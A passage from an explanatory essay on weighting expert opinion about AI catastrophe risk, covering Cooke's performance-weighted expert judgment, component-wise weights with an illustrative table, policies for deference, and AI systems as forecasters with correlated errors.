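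The argument applies only to outsiders who have their own evidence. A physicist whose view of AI comes from Hinton's interviews is more like Goldman's follower than an independent witness. But an engineer who has watched automated systems fail in factories has seen something that most AI researchers have not. Disagreeing with the majority isn't enough to justify giving an outsider weight, since people can reach wrong conclusions independently.

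The correlation between forecasters' errors, r, is also hard to know, because nobody knows the errors in forecasts of catastrophe. The spread of opinion doesn't reveal it, since people who disagree widely can still all lean the same way. High correlation isn't a sign of incompetence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Even without knowing r, a reader who has heard two or three people from the same laboratory or school of thought will learn more from someone who works on different evidence.

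### Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by testing them. Colson and Cooke (2017) explain the procedure in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Experts answer the questions the study is about, which nobody can settle yet. They also answer test questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to these, but the organisers do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the truth.

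Each expert gets two scores from the test questions. The calibration score is, roughly, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least as badly through bad luck. Out of ten 90% ranges, one should miss the true value on average. An expert with two misses scores about 0.26, one with three about 0.07, and one with seven about 0.00001. The full calculation also uses the experts' middle estimates. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower, so that nobody can do well just by giving very wide ranges.

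An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, but anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. For example, if the expert with two misses has an information score of 1 and the expert with three misses has a score of 2, the products are 0.26 and 0.14, and the weights are 65% and 35%. The expert with seven misses falls below the cut-off and gets no weight, however eminent. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the best expert's calibration score was on average about 890,000 times that of the worst expert on the same panel.

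Researchers have compared Cooke's performance weights with equal weights by setting the weights on most of the test questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones but gave much narrower ranges.

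Other researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen looked at 14 earlier studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later looked at 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests removed one question at a time, which is biased against performance weights, and that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software. They may be right, but Cooke invented the performance-weighting method and co-wrote both favourable reviews.

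The 2020 paper also suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges, and less from weighting them. The usual practice of averaging experts' best guesses produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of performance-weighted ranges and 1.46 times as large as those of equally weighted ranges, so the weights themselves account for a difference of only about 13%. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. Their best guesses averaged 533, whereas both ways of combining the full ranges came close to 200. Anyone who surveys scientists about AI could therefore gain a lot just by asking for ranges.

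A panel of this kind would test adjacent-field experts fairly, because a Nobel laureate and a graduate student would face the same questions. It would also be hard to run. Hanea and Nane describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, mentions that suitable experts are scarce and that few know both AI development and the areas where it might do harm. The organisers could easily write test questions about next year's AI systems, but would struggle to find any that resemble the extinction of humanity.

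### A separate weight for each part of the question

A good test result on one subject is weak evidence of how well an expert will do on another, so it makes sense to give an expert separate weights for capability, deployment, failure and severity. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested a similar approach on language models, setting Cooke's weights separately for each subject. This gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, though a single weight for each model also worked well when the model's quality was steady across subjects.

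With two experts, the log-odds rule becomes:

new = prior + w₁ × (expert₁ − prior) + w₂ × (expert₂ − prior)

Every number in the following calculation is invented for illustration. A reader consults an AI researcher and a safety engineer about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040. The reader gives the researcher most of the weight on capability, gives the engineer more weight than the researcher on deployment, and weights them equally on failure. Neither expert knows much about severity, so the reader gives both little weight on it.

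| Question | Reader's prior | AI researcher | Safety engineer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60% | 90% (w = 0.5) | 30% (w = 0.1) | 76% |
| Deployment | 70% | 90% (w = 0.2) | 40% (w = 0.4) | 65% |
| Failure | 20% | 40% (w = 0.3) | 50% (w = 0.3) | 34% |
| Severity | 10% | 50% (w = 0.1) | 5% (w = 0.1) | 11% |
| All four multiplied | 0.8% | 16% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

Applying the capability weights to the two experts' overall figures would have given 3.5%, nearly twice as high. Most of the difference comes from severity. The researcher's 16% depends heavily on the 50% in the severity row, which is a guess about whether a disaster would become a catastrophe. A single overall weight gives that guess more influence because the researcher knows about AI systems.

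The final figure is also most sensitive to the weight with the least evidence behind it. Raising the researcher's weight on severity from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the result from 1.9% to 4.0%, and no track record exists to show which weight is right. Using separate weights also leaves less evidence for each one. Under the earlier formula, with the same guess for s, a record of 40 questions justifies believing about 62% of a forecaster's apparent advantage. If those questions are split evenly into four parts, the record justifies believing only 29% of the advantage on each part. Still, the table shows which weights rest on a record and which on a guess, which a single overall weight would hide.

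### Four policies for choosing whom to follow

Most readers will follow a general policy about whom to believe rather than do this much arithmetic. People who have thought hard about AI risk defend at least four such policies.

Some defer to specialists in AI risk, who have read the arguments and follow the systems closely. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts made smaller errors than superforecasters when predicting AI test results. Critics answer that people who already think the danger is great are the most likely to enter the field, so the specialists' average estimate partly reflects who chooses the work. Critics add that specialists' jobs and standing may depend on the danger being real. This last point is weaker than it looks, because AI developers have just as strong an interest in the opposite conclusion, and anyone who mainly wanted money would earn more working for a developer.

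The case for superforecasters is that AI risk depends on technology, regulation and the behaviour of institutions, and no specialist has a track record across all three. Superforecasters have at least shown good judgment on many kinds of question, and few have a career at stake in this one. But a track record should come from the subject being forecast, and superforecasters have forecast AI test scores poorly. Critics also say that many of them reason from how rarely new technologies have caused extinction, without engaging with the argument that superintelligent AI would be more like a new, cleverer species than a new technology. Neither side's test-score forecasts can settle that dispute, because it is about which past cases to compare AI with. Superforecasters' errors are therefore a good reason to give them less weight on AI's capabilities, but a much weaker reason to give them less weight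 on how severe the harm could be.

Averaging all the groups avoids having to choose between them, and averages usually beat most of the individuals in them. But the result depends on how the average is taken. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, while the midpoint in log-odds is 1.7%. The result also depends on who is included. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Including everybody with an opinion on AI could similarly make the average less accurate.

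The remaining policy is to judge the arguments oneself. Its defenders worry that if everyone defers, opinions spread without anybody checking them, and the public loses the independent views that make averaging useful. Levy thinks a novice who adjudicates between experts makes the same mistake as an expert who judges questions outside their field, and he would rather improve the sources people trust. A reader who finds no clear expert may also conclude too quickly that their own view deserves the extra weight. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. If so, a reader can't count on careful study of the arguments to lead to the right answer.

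It seems best to weight experts differently for different parts of the question. On capability, there are enough results to favour people who follow AI closely and have good recent scores. On severity, nobody has earned a large weight, and a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than any group's figure. Studying the arguments can still show which part of the question an expert's number depends on. Sarma and colleagues recommend another option for governments, which is to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for without first agreeing on a probability, as defence planners do for a war they think unlikely.

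### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 readers could also consult AI systems, which had roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-term questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Wilson's figures are consistent with this. The bots' score against the professionals went from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

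Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update, whereas they normally work in teams. Another complaint is that AI systems may lean on market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The objection about old human forecasts doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which people and bots answered the same new questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters and now thinks it is close. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

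Anyone can now get a competent forecast from an AI system on almost any well-defined question within minutes, so a famous physicist who offers only general good judgment about next year's AI systems adds little. An expert adds more by knowing something an AI system can't find in published text, such as how a particular factory's staff respond to alarms, or by spotting a flaw in the reasoning behind a forecast.

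AI systems also ease the problem of short track records. A system can answer several hundred questions in a season, enough to detect a gap in accuracy that wouldn't show up in ten. But companies replace their models often, and each new model needs its own track record.

Asking several AI systems for a forecast adds less information than it seems to. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By Kish's formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. The models in that study are now old, but Aitchison and colleagues found in June 2026 that many leading models still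 made highly correlated predictions.

On questions about AI catastrophe, averaging a language model's answer with those of Tegmark, Marcus and the superforecasters may also count the same opinions twice, because the model has been trained on what they wrote. The companies that train the models also have a stake in how dangerous AI seems, so Goldman's question about interests applies to the models too.

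AI forecasting systems have the same gap in their track records as human forecasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that benchmarks such as ForecastBench have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Workshop participants were uneasy about using language models in place of scarce experts, but many wanted to test the idea. Until someone tests it, a system that matches superforecasters on elections and interest rates deserves a high weight on similar questions but very little on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.
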